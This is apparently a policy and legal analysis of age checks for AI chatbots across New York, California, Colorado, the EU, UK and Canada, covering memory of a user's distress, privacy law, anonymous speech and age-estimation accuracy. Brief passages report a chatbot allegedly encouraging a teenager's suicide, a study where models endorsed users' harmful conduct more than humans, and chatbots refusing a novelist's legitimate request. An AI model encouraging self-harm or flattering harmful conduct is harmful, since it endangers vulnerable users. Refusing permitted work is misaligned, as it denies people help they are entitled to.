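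In theory, excluding minors is the cheapest option. As Eichen and Leong explain, an operator that identifies and excludes them only has to carry out age assurance and publish a description of how it does so. It avoids the risk assessments and the independent audits, the first of which is due by January 2029 for existing chatbots, according to the text published by the news organisation CalMatters (2026). Adam's Law therefore gives small operators a good financial reason to exclude teenagers, although the law itself does not ban them from chatbots.

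### Colorado requires an estimate, with or without an account

Colorado's HB 26-1263 probably requires age estimation for logged-out users, although much of the bill concerns "account holders". According to the official summary in the Colorado General Assembly's *Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Operator Requirements* (2026), operators must estimate the age of account holders and other users. The Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *HB 26-1263* (2026) describes a duty to estimate the age of "a user" without mentioning accounts. Draft rules issued in August, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules*, remove most of the remaining doubt by covering free services "with or without a gated sign-up".

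Estimating a logged-out visitor's age is hard because the operator has no account history and would need a face scan, a credential, a device signal or clues in the conversation. The draft rules require operators to reassess their estimates as new signals arrive, including information from conversations. The rules list repeated talk of high-school situations as one sign that a user is a minor. Operators would therefore search the messages of a visitor who has given no name for evidence of age, while the same rules require them to collect only what age assurance needs.

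Colorado also differs from New York when the operator isn't sure of a user's age. The special protections in the Colorado act begin when the operator knows that a user is a minor, so an unchecked user does not automatically get the restricted version. But under the draft rules, an operator can't treat someone as an adult on the basis of an inconclusive check, and failing to establish age counts as evidence that the company wilfully ignored signs that a user was a minor. A careful operator would therefore give the minors' version to anyone whose age is in doubt, which is close to New York's result.

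The draft rules forbid operators from making government ID the only way to check age. They allow matching an ID to a live photograph, and they also allow zero-knowledge proofs, which can show that someone is over 18 without revealing anything else. The Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* invited comments until at least 26 October, so details may change before January.

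The April version of Colorado's act, *House Bill 26-1263* (Colorado General Assembly, 2026), protected access to information under the section of the state constitution that guarantees a right to abortion. The summary of the enacted law describes a similar protection. A 16-year-old in Denver who asks about ending a pregnancy should therefore still get an answer, though an operator worried about discussing sex with minors might not realise this.

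### Rules outside these states

Congress has not settled the question, and LaCasse describes the states as acting in the absence of federal action. The best-known proposal is the GUARD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in October 2025. As introduced, it would have barred minors from AI companions and required every chatbot user to hold an account and prove their age, which would have ended logged-out use for adults too. No state law described above goes that far.

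The closest equivalent abroad is in Australia, where industry codes that took effect in March 2026 require companion chatbots that can produce sexually explicit or self-harm material to use age assurance to keep minors away from it. An operator whose chatbot cannot produce such material therefore has less reason to check users' ages.

The UK and the EU started from more general laws. The UK's Online Safety Act, as passed in 2023, requires strong age checks for pornography, including any that a chatbot generates. It applies to other chatbots mainly when they have features such as web search or content sharing between users. The EU's AI Act requires chatbots to disclose that they are AI and bans systems that exploit people's age in ways likely to cause significant harm. It does not require operators to check users' ages.

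### The case for sorting users by age

At the signing in New York, Hochul shared a letter from a California mother whose 16-year-old son had died by suicide. He had told a chatbot, but not his parents, that he meant to harm himself, and she said the chatbot had encouraged him. Parents in this position argue that they can't supervise a conversation they don't know about, so the company has to recognise when a user is a child. Asking for a birth date has not achieved this, since many children under 13 already use chatbots.

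Parents also have a good reason to distrust universal protection. If everyone uses the same version, adults will complain about every restriction, and because adults pay for most subscriptions, companies would tend to keep only the restrictions adults will tolerate. A separate version for minors can be much stricter because its restrictions don't affect adults.

Enforcement gives attorneys general another reason to want age checks. When a law protects only known minors, the state must prove that a company knew a user was a minor, which is harder if the company avoided finding out. Under the Colorado draft, not knowing is no defence and may itself be an offence.

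Common Sense Media, the children's advocacy group, first tried to keep minors off nearly all companion chatbots. It sponsored AB 1064, a 2025 California bill that would have barred them from any companion chatbot foreseeably capable of harms such as encouraging self-harm. Few chatbots would be open to minors under that standard, since a system that can discuss anything can foreseeably get some of it wrong. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. In his veto message, which the California Legislature quoted in a later analysis, he objected to the breadth of the bill's restrictions on conversational AI. He wanted a law that would still let young people use AI safely.

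Common Sense Media then joined OpenAI in early 2026 to propose a ballot measure on chatbots, which they dropped after other child safety groups objected to it and to bypassing the legislature (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 1119*, 2026). Although Common Sense Media is one of OpenAI's sharpest critics, both gain from sorting users by age, because the advocates get a stricter product for minors and the company gets a freer one for adults.

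Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in September 2025 that the company wants to treat adults like adults. He gave the example of a novelist who asks for help with a story that depicts a suicide. The request is legitimate, but a chatbot built to treat every user as a possible 14-year-old in trouble will refuse it or produce something useless. Across a billion users, such failures add up to a serious drawback, which advocates of universal protection tend to leave out.

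### The case for one safe version

Civil liberties groups start from the number of adults an age check affects. If one user in ten is under 18, the operator must check nine adults for every minor, and if one in fifty is, it must check 49. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, opposes age-check mandates, including the GUARD Act, because they burden everyone's access to lawful speech and create records that can leak or be misused. People without current identity documents can lose access entirely. For someone asking about an abortion or a violent husband, whether a record exists may matter more than how well the operator protects it.

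Not all privacy advocates oppose Adam's Law. Oakland Privacy, a California group, offered to support the bill if legislators made it stronger. The group may have been more open to the bill because it lets operators leave users unidentified if they protect everyone alike.

Another objection to age checks, separate from privacy, is that a chatbot that is unsafe for a child in crisis is unlikely to be safe for an adult in crisis. Sophie Rottenberg was 29 when she confided in ChatGPT, and no age check would have changed the version she used. The committee's analysis cites a letter in which 42 attorneys general warned AI companies that flattering and delusional answers are a danger to people in general. It also cites a Stanford study in which AI models endorsed users' deceptive, harmful or illegal behaviour 49% more often than human respondents did. That study concerned disputes between people,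 not suicidal thoughts, but it shows that excessive agreement is not just a problem for teenagers.

New York's list illustrates the objection. It includes encouraging a user not to seek professional help and producing output that facilitates suicide. Nothing in the new law itself prevents an operator from offering either to an adult who has passed an age check. It is strange to class help with suicide as a feature that becomes acceptable at 18, even though other laws and the threat of lawsuits still apply and no sensible company would advertise such a product.

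Business groups object to the cost and detail of the rules. A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce called an earlier version of Adam's Law too prescriptive and opposed it unless amended, while the American Innovators Network warned of disproportionate costs for startups. The legislature made some concessions, such as requiring an audit every two years instead of every year, as the July draft had. But the complaint about startups is still a strong one, because a company with half as many users doesn't pay half as much for an audit. If small operators respond by excluding minors, teenagers will be left with the largest companies, whether or not those offer the best help.

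Teenagers could lose a source of support, and they have had little say in the decision. Most of the young people in RAND's survey who talked to a chatbot about their distress had told no one about it. If a chatbot with good safeguards excludes them, some will turn to one that protects them less.

Even a version built for minors can fail them. California's one-hour limit has no stated exception for a user in distress, and nobody can extend it without a linked parent account. A 16-year-old who hasn't told their parents could reach the limit in the middle of a crucial conversation. The operator may still refer them to a helpline, and ending a long, unhealthy session may sometimes be right.

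Sorting users by age adds protection only for features that are acceptable for adults and harmful to minors. Sexually explicit material is one, since many adults want it and almost nobody thinks children should have it. The novelist's request also belongs in this group, though less clearly, because people of any age can easily disguise a dangerous question by claiming to be writing a novel. Other features, such as encouraging secrecy or helping with self-harm, are bad for everybody, and an operator should remove them for everybody.

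A service built for health, abuse or suicidal thoughts has little need for adult features, so it gains almost nothing from checking ages and risks losing the people it is meant to help. It should give everyone the same careful version. Age checks are more useful for a general-purpose chatbot, but it can leave the careful version open to all and ask for proof of age only when someone wants an adult feature. New York's law and California's universal option both allow this. The main weakness, which also appeared in the Wisconsin clinics, is that users may not believe the check applies only to some features.

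### Remembering a user's earlier distress

Memory is the hardest feature to classify because it can both protect and harm the same person. A user might tell a chatbot on Monday that they want to die, then ask on Thursday, in a new conversation, how many sleeping tablets are too many. A chatbot that can see Monday's message can treat the question as a possible emergency. Otherwise, it may take the user for a careful patient or a worried parent.

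But a companion that remembers a user's despair can also bring it up again every night, and can become the only confidant the user has told the whole story. Legislators had this use of memory in mind, and they have restricted memory in different ways. The table shows how the rules would treat Monday's message on Thursday, using Colorado's draft rules as they stood in August.

| User | New York | California | Colorado |
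|---|---|---|---|
| Known to be 16 | The chatbot may not use it | Memory off by default unless the operator has special controls, but safety information is exempt | Memory off by default, though the teenager can turn it on |
| Age not established | The chatbot may not use it | Memory off if the operator protects everyone alike | No automatic ban, but an inconclusive check does not make the user an adult |
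| Shown to be an adult | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

If the operator checks ages, the 40-year-old keeps memory in all three states, so the chatbot can connect Thursday's question with Monday's message. For the 16-year-old, the rules depend on the state. New York bars the chatbot from using information about a user's health, wellbeing or personal matters if it came from an earlier session or is more than twelve hours old. The clause has no exception for safety. Read literally, it also stops the chatbot from taking into account a nut allergy the teenager mentioned last month when they ask for a recipe.

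Hochul said that chatbots would no longer be allowed to keep sensitive information about a minor's health, but the clause restricts only the use of that information and does not mention storage. A company could therefore comply while keeping a full record of a teenager's conversation, as long as its chatbot did not draw on it. The teenager would lose the benefit of a chatbot that remembers them, and the company would still hold their sensitive information.

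California avoids the worst of this by excluding information "necessary to ensure the child's safety" from its definition of memory. For users aged 16 and over, it also appears to permit memory by default if the operator has controls that stop it from reinforcing or extending risky conversations. The July draft would have required operators to delete minors' conversations within 48 hours unless a parent agreed to memory. In the most serious cases, the final law instead requires operators to keep records showing a risk of self-harm for at least three years.

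Colorado's draft turns memory off by default for minors but lets them change the setting. Operators need not delete information kept to safeguard a minor, but the draft doesn't specify whether the chatbot may use that information when answering a later question.

If the operator gives everyone the minors' version, the 40-year-old loses the chatbot's memory feature along with the teenager. In New York, the chatbot would then miss the connection for both of them. In California, the safety exception should help, but it refers to the safety of "the child", so it is unclear whether an operator may rely on it for an adult it is only treating as a child. The sensible reading is that it may, and the attorney general could settle the question with a brief clarification.

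Excluding minors treats the two users most differently. The 40-year-old passes the check and keeps memory. If the check works, the 16-year-old has no conversation on either day, and nobody at the company learns about Monday. If the check wrongly classes the teenager as an adult, they get unrestricted memory on a service with no version for minors and no linked parent. Mistakes are also worse for adults under exclusion, because an adult wrongly classed as a minor loses the whole service instead of a few features.

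None of this helps a person who uses the chatbot without an account. The operator can use proof of age to confirm that Thursday's visitor is over 18, but not that they are the same person who wrote on Monday. Remembering a user between visits therefore requires at least a pseudonym, whatever the law permits.

Even if a chatbot can't remember earlier sessions, it can ask users about their safety in the current one. When someone wants to know how many tablets are too many, it can give brief safety information and ask whether they are thinking of hurting themselves. It can use the answer without breaking any memory rule, because the user gives it in the same session. Asking works equally well for a teenager, an adult and a stranger.

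Even asking a user about suicide is awkward in New York, because its new law restricts twelve features, including unsolicited questions about emotions that go beyond a direct response to the user. An operator could defend the question by citing the state's older companion law, which remains in force and requires a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts. It would be safer for the attorney general to state plainly that asking about suicide is allowed.

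## Staying within privacy law and the right to speak anonymously

An operator that collects more information about its users, by choice or because a new chatbot law requires it, must also comply with privacy law. In the EU and the UK, it needs a legal basis for all the personal data it uses. In the United States, it may generally collect personal data unless a statute covers the data, the user or the type of company. A face scan that is illegal in France could lead to a class action in Illinois and be legal in a US state with no biometric law.

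### European data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers companies that offer services to people in the EU, wherever they are based. The UK kept a similar version after Brexit. The GDPR applies to any information about a person whom somebody could reasonably identify. This includes data from pseudonymous accounts and often from logged-out use, because an IP address or a cookie can single out a user.

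Data minimisation limits an operator to the data it needs for a stated purpose. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together Europe's national privacy regulators, applied this rule to age checks in its *Statement 1/2025 on Age Assurance* (2025). In its example, a third party does the check and tells the operator only whether the user is "over" or "under" the age threshold.

An operator needs one of six legal grounds to process any personal data, such as consent, a legal obligation or a legitimate interest that the user's interests don't outweigh. To process health data, it also needs a second justification from a stricter list, and for a commercial chatbot the only realistic one is usually the user's explicit consent. In 2024, the EU's Court of Justice held that an online order for a pharmacy medicine is health data even if no prescription is needed and the buyer might want it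 for someone else. A message about self-harm probably counts as health data too, since it reveals far more than an order for hay fever tablets.

Under Article 11 of the GDPR, an operator that doesn't need to identify people for its own purposes need not collect more information just to comply with the regulation. Companies sometimes argue that they must know who their users are to respect their privacy rights, for example to send someone a copy of their data, but this rule mostly defeats that argument. If a logged-out user asks for a copy of Tuesday's conversation and the operator can show that it can't tell which one was theirs, it may decline the request unless the user supplies information that identifies the conversation.

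Article 11 only concerns duties under the GDPR, so it is no defence against a separate law that requires age checks. It also offers little help to an operator that stores IP addresses and two years of linked conversations, because that operator would struggle to show that it can't identify anyone.

Before starting anything likely to put people's rights at high risk, an operator must write a data protection impact assessment. The assessment describes what the operator will do with the data, why that is necessary, what could go wrong and how the operator will reduce the risks. A large chatbot that handles health conversations almost certainly needs one already, and the EDPB expects many age checks to need one too. If the remaining risk is high, the operator must consult its regulator before it begins.

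The EDPB accepts age checks but wants operators to use the least intrusive measure that works. It says that checking everyone's age would be unnecessary and disproportionate for a service that is free of risk and suitable for all audiences. An age check should not give the operator a new way to identify, locate or track people, and users who can't or don't want to use one method should have another. The EDPB also has serious doubts about self-declared ages when the risks are high, so an operator can't satisfy it just by collecting as little data as possible.

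The UK regulator's children's code, in force since 2020, offers a choice much like the one in California's Adam's Law. A service likely to attract children must either establish users' ages with a certainty that suits the risks or apply the code's standards to everyone. An operator can therefore lawfully leave its users unidentified if it gives every user the protections meant for children.

### Using data to save a life

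The GDPR allows an operator to use personal data when this is necessary to protect someone's vital interests, which in practice means their life or physical safety. An operator might rely on this ground to send an ambulance to a suicidal user. If the data concerns health, however, the exception applies only when the person is physically or legally incapable of giving consent.

Someone who has taken an overdose and stopped replying probably meets that condition. Someone who types "I'm going to do it tonight, don't call anyone" may not, because they can communicate and have just refused. An operator could argue that a person in an acute crisis can't make a free decision, and few regulators would want to punish a company for saving a life. Still, it would be better for lawmakers to settle the question than to leave it to an employee working through a queue of alerts.

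UK law is clearer. The Data Protection Act 2018 lets organisations use health data without consent to protect a child or an adult at risk if asking for consent would undermine the protection and other conditions are met. A 2025 act also made safeguarding vulnerable people a recognised ground for using ordinary personal data, so the operator doesn't have to weigh its interests against the user's each time.

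Neither version justifies collecting every user's name and address in advance. The emergency ground covers only what is necessary to protect a person in danger, and most users will never be in danger.

### Whether EU law requires an age check

A legal obligation would be the easiest ground for an age check, but no EU-wide law clearly requires a standalone chatbot to run one. The Digital Services Act (DSA) requires online platforms to protect minors. It lists age verification among the measures that very large platforms can take to reduce risks, but the Future of Privacy Forum's *The EU Commission's Approach to Age Verification* finds it still unclear whether such checks will be voluntary or mandatory. A chatbot that answers one user at a time probably isn't a platform under the DSA anyway, because it doesn't spread users' content to the public.

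The EDPB's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026) allow services that are platforms to rely on the duty to protect minors as a ground for necessary and proportionate age checks. Platforms should avoid methods that unambiguously identify users, and should not permanently store a user's age or age range on the basis of that duty alone. Following child-safety guidance doesn't guarantee compliance with the GDPR. The EDPB had already pressed this point on the European Commission in 2025, according to Agence Europe's *EDPB asks European Commission for guarantees on GDPR compliance*.

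On 17 September 2026, the Commission proposed the EU KIDS Act, which would give operators a firmer legal basis. The act is best known for its proposed minimum age of 15 for social media accounts, but *Der geplante EU KIDS Act* (Dreyer) explains that it would also cover AI companions and general chatbots that people in the EU can reach. *EU Commission proposes broad scope for tiered age assurance* (Burt, 2026) describes the plan to extend age checks to AI services, with the EU's digital identity wallets as the long-term method.

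Wojciech Wiewiórowski, the European Data Protection Supervisor, who advises on new EU laws, supports the aim but wants fewer age checks. *EU-Datenschutzbehörde warnt vor Alterskontrollen* (Meineck, 2026) summarises his opinion of 12 November. He asks legislators to identify which features need an age check, and whether safe design for everyone could protect children equally well. He warns that rules that shield only minors from a harmful practice could unintentionally weaken protection for vulnerable adults. He wants the duties to begin only when suitable tools are available across the EU.

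Digital rights campaigners and technology companies also object. Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, Schmon (2026) argues in *EU Kids Act Won't Keep the Internet Accountable and Trustworthy* that age gates undermine every user's privacy. Peters (2026) makes a similar complaint for an industry association in *EU Online Age Checks Make Privacy Trade-Offs Unavoidable, CCIA Europe Warns*. The association's members have a financial reason to object, since they would have to pay for the checks, but Wiewiórowski has no such interest and reached much the same conclusion. The European Parliament and the member states have yet to agree on their positions.

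### A selfie before talking about self-harm

Suppose a 40-year-old woman in Lyon tells a chatbot that she has started cutting herself again. Before it will continue, the chatbot asks for a selfie so that software can estimate her age.

The operator first has to show that it needs the selfie. A conversation about self-harm carries some risk, so the EDPB's example of an unjustified check doesn't settle whether this one is justified. But it would be less intrusive to give the user the same careful answer a teenager would get. She needs that care too, and the chatbot can provide it without seeing her face. The operator would have a better case if the check unlocked something suitable only for adults, and if the operator asked for the selfie at a calmer moment.

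The operator also needs a legal ground for the check. The user's consent is a weak one, because a person in distress who must take a selfie to use the chatbot isn't choosing freely. The vital-interests ground doesn't apply either, since knowing that she is over 18 won't save her life. That leaves legitimate interests, which requires the operator to weigh its reasons for the check against her privacy and to be able to defend the result.

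Software that only estimates age from a photo arguably does not use biometric data in the GDPR's strict sense, which covers data used to identify a particular person. Comparing a selfie with a passport does identify the user, so it would normally require explicit consent. If the operator asks for selfies only when people mention self-harm, a record of the request is itself health data. An operator that asks at sign-up, or when a user requests an adult feature, avoids creating that record.

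The table applies these rules to each piece of information. The GDPR sets no fixed time limits, so the last column gives a reasonable reading of its rule that data may be kept no longer than necessary.

| Information | May the operator collect it? | Ground | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her message | Yes, in order to answer it | Providing the service she asked for, plus explicit consent because it is health data | Until the session ends, or for as long as she wants it saved |
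| A selfie for age estimation | Only if nothing milder works and she has another option | Legitimate interests, or a legal obligation if the EU creates one | Until the software gives a result |
| A passport photo to match with the selfie | Only if an estimate is not enough | As for the selfie, plus explicit consent | Until the comparison is finished |
| The result, "over 18" | Yes, if the check was lawful | The same as for the check | One session, or while an account needs it |
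| "Checked because of self-harm" | No | None | Not at all |
| Evidence that the system works | Yes | The duty to demonstrate compliance | Several years, without data about individual users |

The operator must delete the selfie and still be able to prove that it handled the image lawfully. The EDPB recommends considering a no-log policy, which would leave no record of the personal data used in an age check after the check is done, but it also wants authorities to be able to audit these checks. An operator that relies on consent must also be able to demonstrate that the user gave it. A no-log policy should prevent the operator from keeping a record that this woman agreed to a face scan at 2 a.m. alongside a conversation about cutting herself.

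The operator can avoid most of the conflict by keeping evidence about the system instead of about each user. It can keep the impact assessment, its contract with the company that runs the check, the wording of the consent screen, error rates from tests on volunteers, and daily totals of checks and deletions. An auditor can run test accounts through the process and check whether the images have been deleted. To prove that a user consented, the operator can store the date and the version of the consent screen with the account, without the topic of conversation.

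Complaints are harder to deal with. If the software wrongly estimates the woman's age as 16 and the operator has deleted her photo, nobody can find out why. The EDPB wants people to be able to challenge such mistakes, but keeping her photo in case she complains would mean keeping everyone's. Letting her try again with a different method would usually solve her problem, though it would not explain the error.

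The GDPR also lets operators refuse to delete data that they need to meet a legal obligation or defend a legal claim. A company facing lawsuits over suicides has an incentive to stretch this exception. The exception might justify keeping a conversation that somebody has already complained about, but the remote possibility of a lawsuit is a poor reason to keep large numbers of selfies. California's duty to keep records of serious self-harm risk for at least three years doesn't qualify as a legal obligation here, because the exception covers only obligations under EU or member state law. An operator that applied the California rule worldwide would probably violate the GDPR.

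### Why American health privacy law rarely applies

The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) covers health insurers, most doctors and hospitals, the clearinghouses that process their claims, and companies that handle patient information for them. It doesn't protect everything people say about their health, though many Americans assume it does. A person who tells ChatGPT about their depression is usually dealing with none of these organizations, so what they say can have very little legal protection. If a hospital offers its patients a chatbot built on the same model, the same words can have strong protection, because the operator is working for the hospital and HIPAA normally applies.

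The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, can act when a company breaks its own privacy promises. In 2023, the online therapy company BetterHelp agreed to pay $7.8 million after the FTC accused it of sharing customers' health information with Facebook and other advertisers despite promising to keep it private. Such enforcement gives operators a reason to keep their privacy promises, but also to limit what they promise.

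### Children's privacy and the FTC's position on age checks

The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) requires a parent's verified consent before an operator collects personal information from a child under 13. It applies to services directed at children and to operators that know they are dealing with a child. An age check meant to help an operator comply with COPPA can therefore violate it, because the check may collect an image of a child's face without a parent's consent.

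The FTC dealt with this problem on 25 February 2026, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *FTC Promotes Age Verification in Children's Privacy Enforcement Statement* (2026). It voted 2–0 not to enforce the consent requirement against general-audience and mixed-audience services that collect information solely to determine age. These services must use the information for nothing else, delete it promptly, and share it only with companies they have reason to believe can protect it. They must also tell parents and children clearly what they collect, keep it reasonably secure, and take reasonable steps to choose a method likely to be accurate.

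The FTC's statement is a promise about enforcement and does not change the law. The promise lasts until the FTC amends its rule or withdraws the statement. State attorneys general can also sue under COPPA, and it does not bind them. The promise does nothing for users aged 13 to 17, because COPPA requires parental consent only for children under 13.

Privacy groups disagree about whether the FTC's older rules on parental consent are a good model for approving age checks. Under those rules, the agency names acceptable methods and companies can apply to add new ones. In EPIC's *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, Consumer Federation of America* (2026), three advocacy groups recommend a similar process for Colorado. They want the state to favour methods that run on the user's device or use zero-knowledge proofs, and to allow collection of only the data strictly necessary to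 tell whether someone is a minor.

FPF's *Pre-Rulemaking for the Automated Decision-Making Technology (Senate Bill 26-189) and Chatbot Safety* (2026) cites the FTC's list of approved methods as a warning. Companies stick to those methods because they fear liability and because the FTC is slow to approve new ones and rejects many applications. An outdated method can then force operators to collect more data than a newer one would. FPF prefers general standards and wants to let operators reuse the age range a phone's operating system already supplies. A list of approved methods is easier to enforce, but limits on data collection and error rates would let operators adopt a more private method without waiting for permission.

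FPF also points out that operators have to analyse messages about despair, relationships and violence to detect a crisis, while privacy law requires them to use as little of that information as possible. Better age checks can't solve this problem. Colorado requires a suicide protocol, but FPF argues that lawmakers may still need to clarify what data operators can use to detect risk, how long they can keep it and what limits apply afterwards.

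### State laws on health data and faces

Washington's My Health My Data Act, passed in 2023, covers many companies that HIPAA does not. It protects information that reveals a person's physical or mental health, including inferences a company draws from other data. The information can be linked to a cookie or an IP address instead of a name, so the act can cover a logged-out conversation about depression. An operator needs consent to collect more health data than the requested service requires. Consumers can sue under the act, but not under a similar law in Nevada.

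Washington's definition of health data includes biometric data, but the best-known law on face scans is the Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008. Before a company scans someone's face geometry, it must explain in writing why it wants the scan and how long it will keep the data, and get a written release. It must destroy the data once the purpose for collecting it has been met, or within three years of the person's last contact with the company, whichever comes first. Each person affected can sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one, so a mistake that affects 100,000 people could cost $100 million even at the lower rate.

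The Illinois law fairly clearly covers matching a selfie with an ID photo, but it is less certain whether it covers age estimation. In 2024, a federal appeals court ruled in a case against Meta that the law doesn't cover face data that can't identify anyone. That ruling helps companies whose software estimates an age and discards everything else, but an operator has a weaker defence if it keeps the photo "to improve the model".

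### Telling someone in an emergency

The US Stored Communications Act generally stops providers of communication services from revealing the contents of users' messages. However, a provider may give relevant messages and account records to a government body, such as the police, if it believes in good faith that an emergency involving a danger of death or serious physical injury requires disclosure without delay.

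The exception permits disclosure but doesn't require it. It covers only disclosure to government bodies, so it would not by itself allow an operator to send a user's messages to a worried sister or a private crisis charity. The user could consent to that in advance under a separate exception. Courts have not settled how far the act covers chatbots, where the company that stores the message is arguably also its recipient. If the act does not apply, users lose its ban on disclosure and have to rely on the operator's promises and state law.

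Canada's federal private-sector privacy law, the Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act, is broader. An organisation may disclose personal information without consent to anyone, such as a relative or a police officer, who needs it because of an emergency that threatens a person's life, health or security. If the person whose information it disclosed is alive, the organisation must tell them in writing without delay.

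The Canadian notice rule is a good safeguard against secret reporting, and other countries could benefit from copying it. But it works poorly for anonymous users, because an operator without their contact details can only leave a message in a chat they may never reopen.

A duty to report would raise harder questions than permission to report does, because the state would be making companies search private conversations. Canada's constitution protects people against unreasonable searches. Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026) lists that right and freedom of expression among the rights that the proposed Digital Safety Act engages. A law can limit either right if the government can justify the limit.

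### The right to speak anonymously

The First Amendment to the US Constitution restricts governments, so it does not stop a private operator from demanding a passport from every user. The constitutional question arises when a law requires the operator to do so.

In 1988, Margaret McIntyre handed out leaflets against a school tax in Westerville, Ohio. Some were signed only "Concerned Parents and Tax Payers," and the state fined her $100 for leaving out her name. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the Supreme Court ruled 7–2 that the fine violated the First Amendment. It held that an author's decision to remain anonymous is part of the freedom of speech, partly because people with unpopular views may otherwise face retaliation.

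McIntyre was speaking to the public about politics, which is the kind of speech the Court protects most. Someone who asks a chatbot about a rash has no audience and mainly wants information, so *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965) is a closer precedent. Congress had told the post office to hold back "communist political propaganda" from abroad unless the addressee returned a card asking for it. The Court struck down the rule because people would hesitate to identify themselves as wanting such material. Someone who has to show ID before asking about abortion or heroin might hesitate for the same reason.

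The strongest precedent for age checks is *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, which the Supreme Court decided in June 2025. Texas required sites to verify visitors' ages if more than a third of their content was sexual material harmful to minors. The Court upheld the law 6–3. Justice Clarence Thomas reasoned that minors have no right to such material, that a state can't keep it from them without checking ages, and that the burden on adults is incidental. The law therefore only had to serve an important interest without burdening substantially more speech than necessary. Justice Elena Kagan, dissenting, wanted a stricter test because the law made it harder for adults to see speech they have a right to see.

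The ruling probably supports age checks for chatbots that produce pornography. It offers much less support for checking everyone who discusses suicide, drugs or sexual health, because minors do have a right to most speech on those subjects, even when adults would rather they didn't hear it. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors and refused to create a new category of speech that is unprotected for children.

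States have two good replies. First, the new chatbot laws mostly regulate how a product behaves, such as whether it flatters users or pretends to love them, and courts often review laws more leniently when they don't target particular ideas. Second, New York and California let adults who haven't had their age checked keep using a restricted chatbot, which burdens speech less than shutting them out would. This reply is weaker where the restrictions reduce what adults can learn, as California's limits on health advice might.

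The other reply is that a chatbot's output may not be speech. In May 2025, Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, declined at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's death to hold that Character.AI's output was protected speech. The parties later agreed to settle, so no appeals court reviewed her reasoning. Even if she was right about the output, the user's messages are human speech, and an identity check burdens them too.

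The court cases that come closest to testing age checks for chatbots concern app stores and social media. Texas passed a law requiring app stores to verify users' ages and get parents' consent before minors download apps, including chatbots. Judge Robert Pitman blocked the law in December 2025, before it took effect, comparing it to making every bookshop check customers' ages at the door. Texas appealed to the Fifth Circuit, which had earlier sided with the state over age checks for pornography sites.

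In California, the industry group NetChoice has challenged the age checks in a 2024 law on social media feeds. The Ninth Circuit held in September 2025 that it was too early to decide that challenge, because the requirement did not begin until 2027 and the state had not finished its regulations. The regulations are due by the end of 2026, so the court's reasons for waiting will soon no longer apply.

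## Estimating age from behaviour or a face

An operator that must treat minors differently can estimate users' ages instead of asking everyone for an identity document. OpenAI estimates age from how people use ChatGPT, and if a user disputes the result, an outside firm may then estimate it from a selfie. With either method, it is easy to tell a 12-year-old from a 40-year-old but hard to tell a 17-year-old from a 19-year-old.

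### How ChatGPT predicts a user's age

OpenAI began rolling out age prediction on ChatGPT's consumer plans on 20 January 2026. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), the model uses a user's topics, active hours, account age, stated age and patterns of use over time. Someone who is inactive during school hours and asks about algebra in the evening seems to be a teenager but could be a maths teacher, so the model combines the signals to estimate whether the user is under 18.

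If the model has too little information or its age estimate is uncertain, the account gets the more restricted version. New accounts have almost no history, so people who often start again under a new pseudonym are presumably more likely to get this version.

The prediction can override the birth date a user gave, and it can change. OpenAI may move an adult's account into ChatGPT for Teens even after they have used the full version for months. The account keeps working, and OpenAI sends an email and shows a prompt to verify their age. The teen version reduces graphic violence, sexual or romantic roleplay, dangerous viral challenges and content that promotes extreme dieting. It also avoids romantic language and any suggestion that the chatbot has feelings, according to *ChatGPT for Teens* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI shows no ads in these accounts.

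To appeal, the user selects "Verify age" in the account settings and goes through Persona's selfie or ID check, which gives OpenAI a birth date or an estimated age but no images. If the result is 18 or over, OpenAI lifts the restrictions and stops running age prediction on that account.

Adults can also stop the behavioural analysis by verifying their age in advance, which requires giving Persona a selfie or an ID. OpenAI doesn't offer this option on every account.

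### From a selfie to an age

Developers train age estimation software on photographs of people whose ages they know, and Persona used more than a million. When a user takes a selfie, Persona's system checks the lighting, the blur and the size of the face, and may ask the user to adjust the camera. A neural network on its servers then estimates the user's age from the image, and the operator's rules determine what happens next.

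The usual measure of accuracy is the mean absolute error, the average number of years by which the software's estimates are too high or too low. If it estimates 18 and 24 for two people who are both 20, its errors are two and four years, and the mean is three. On a benchmark of about 200,000 images, Persona reports a mean error of 1.8 years for ages 13 to 17, 2.3 years for ages 18 to 24, and 3.6 years for ages 25 to 70.

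An average can hide rare but enormous errors. In an Australian trial, Persona's software estimated that a 15-year-old was 62.

Age estimates are typically off by about two years, so a service that accepted everyone who looked 18 would let in many 17-year-olds. Operators therefore add a buffer, accepting only people whose estimated age is well above the legal limit and sending everyone else to another check. British and Australian documents often call this "Challenge 25" when the threshold is 25, and Persona recommends a smaller buffer of 2.5 to 3 years. With a three-year buffer, an 18-year-old whose age the software estimates correctly still has to prove it another way.

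### What the US tests found

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the largest public test of this software. The August 2025 update of *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024) covers 33 programs and uses about 11 million photographs from visa applications, immigration offices, border crossings and arrests.

The table shows how often three of the programs estimated that people of each age in the immigration office photographs were 25 or over. Regula's program was among the best, Yoti's newest was in the middle, and the last column shows the weakest. The rates are averages across both sexes and six regions of birth.

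| True age | Regula | Yoti | Weakest program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 24.6% |
| 15 | 0.4% | 1.7% | 33.6% |
| 16 | 1.2% | 3.9% | 44.4% |
| 17 | 2.4% | 6.7% | 52.2% |
| 18 | 4.0% | 8.7% | 59.0% |
| 20 | 12.0% | 24.2% | 71.7% |

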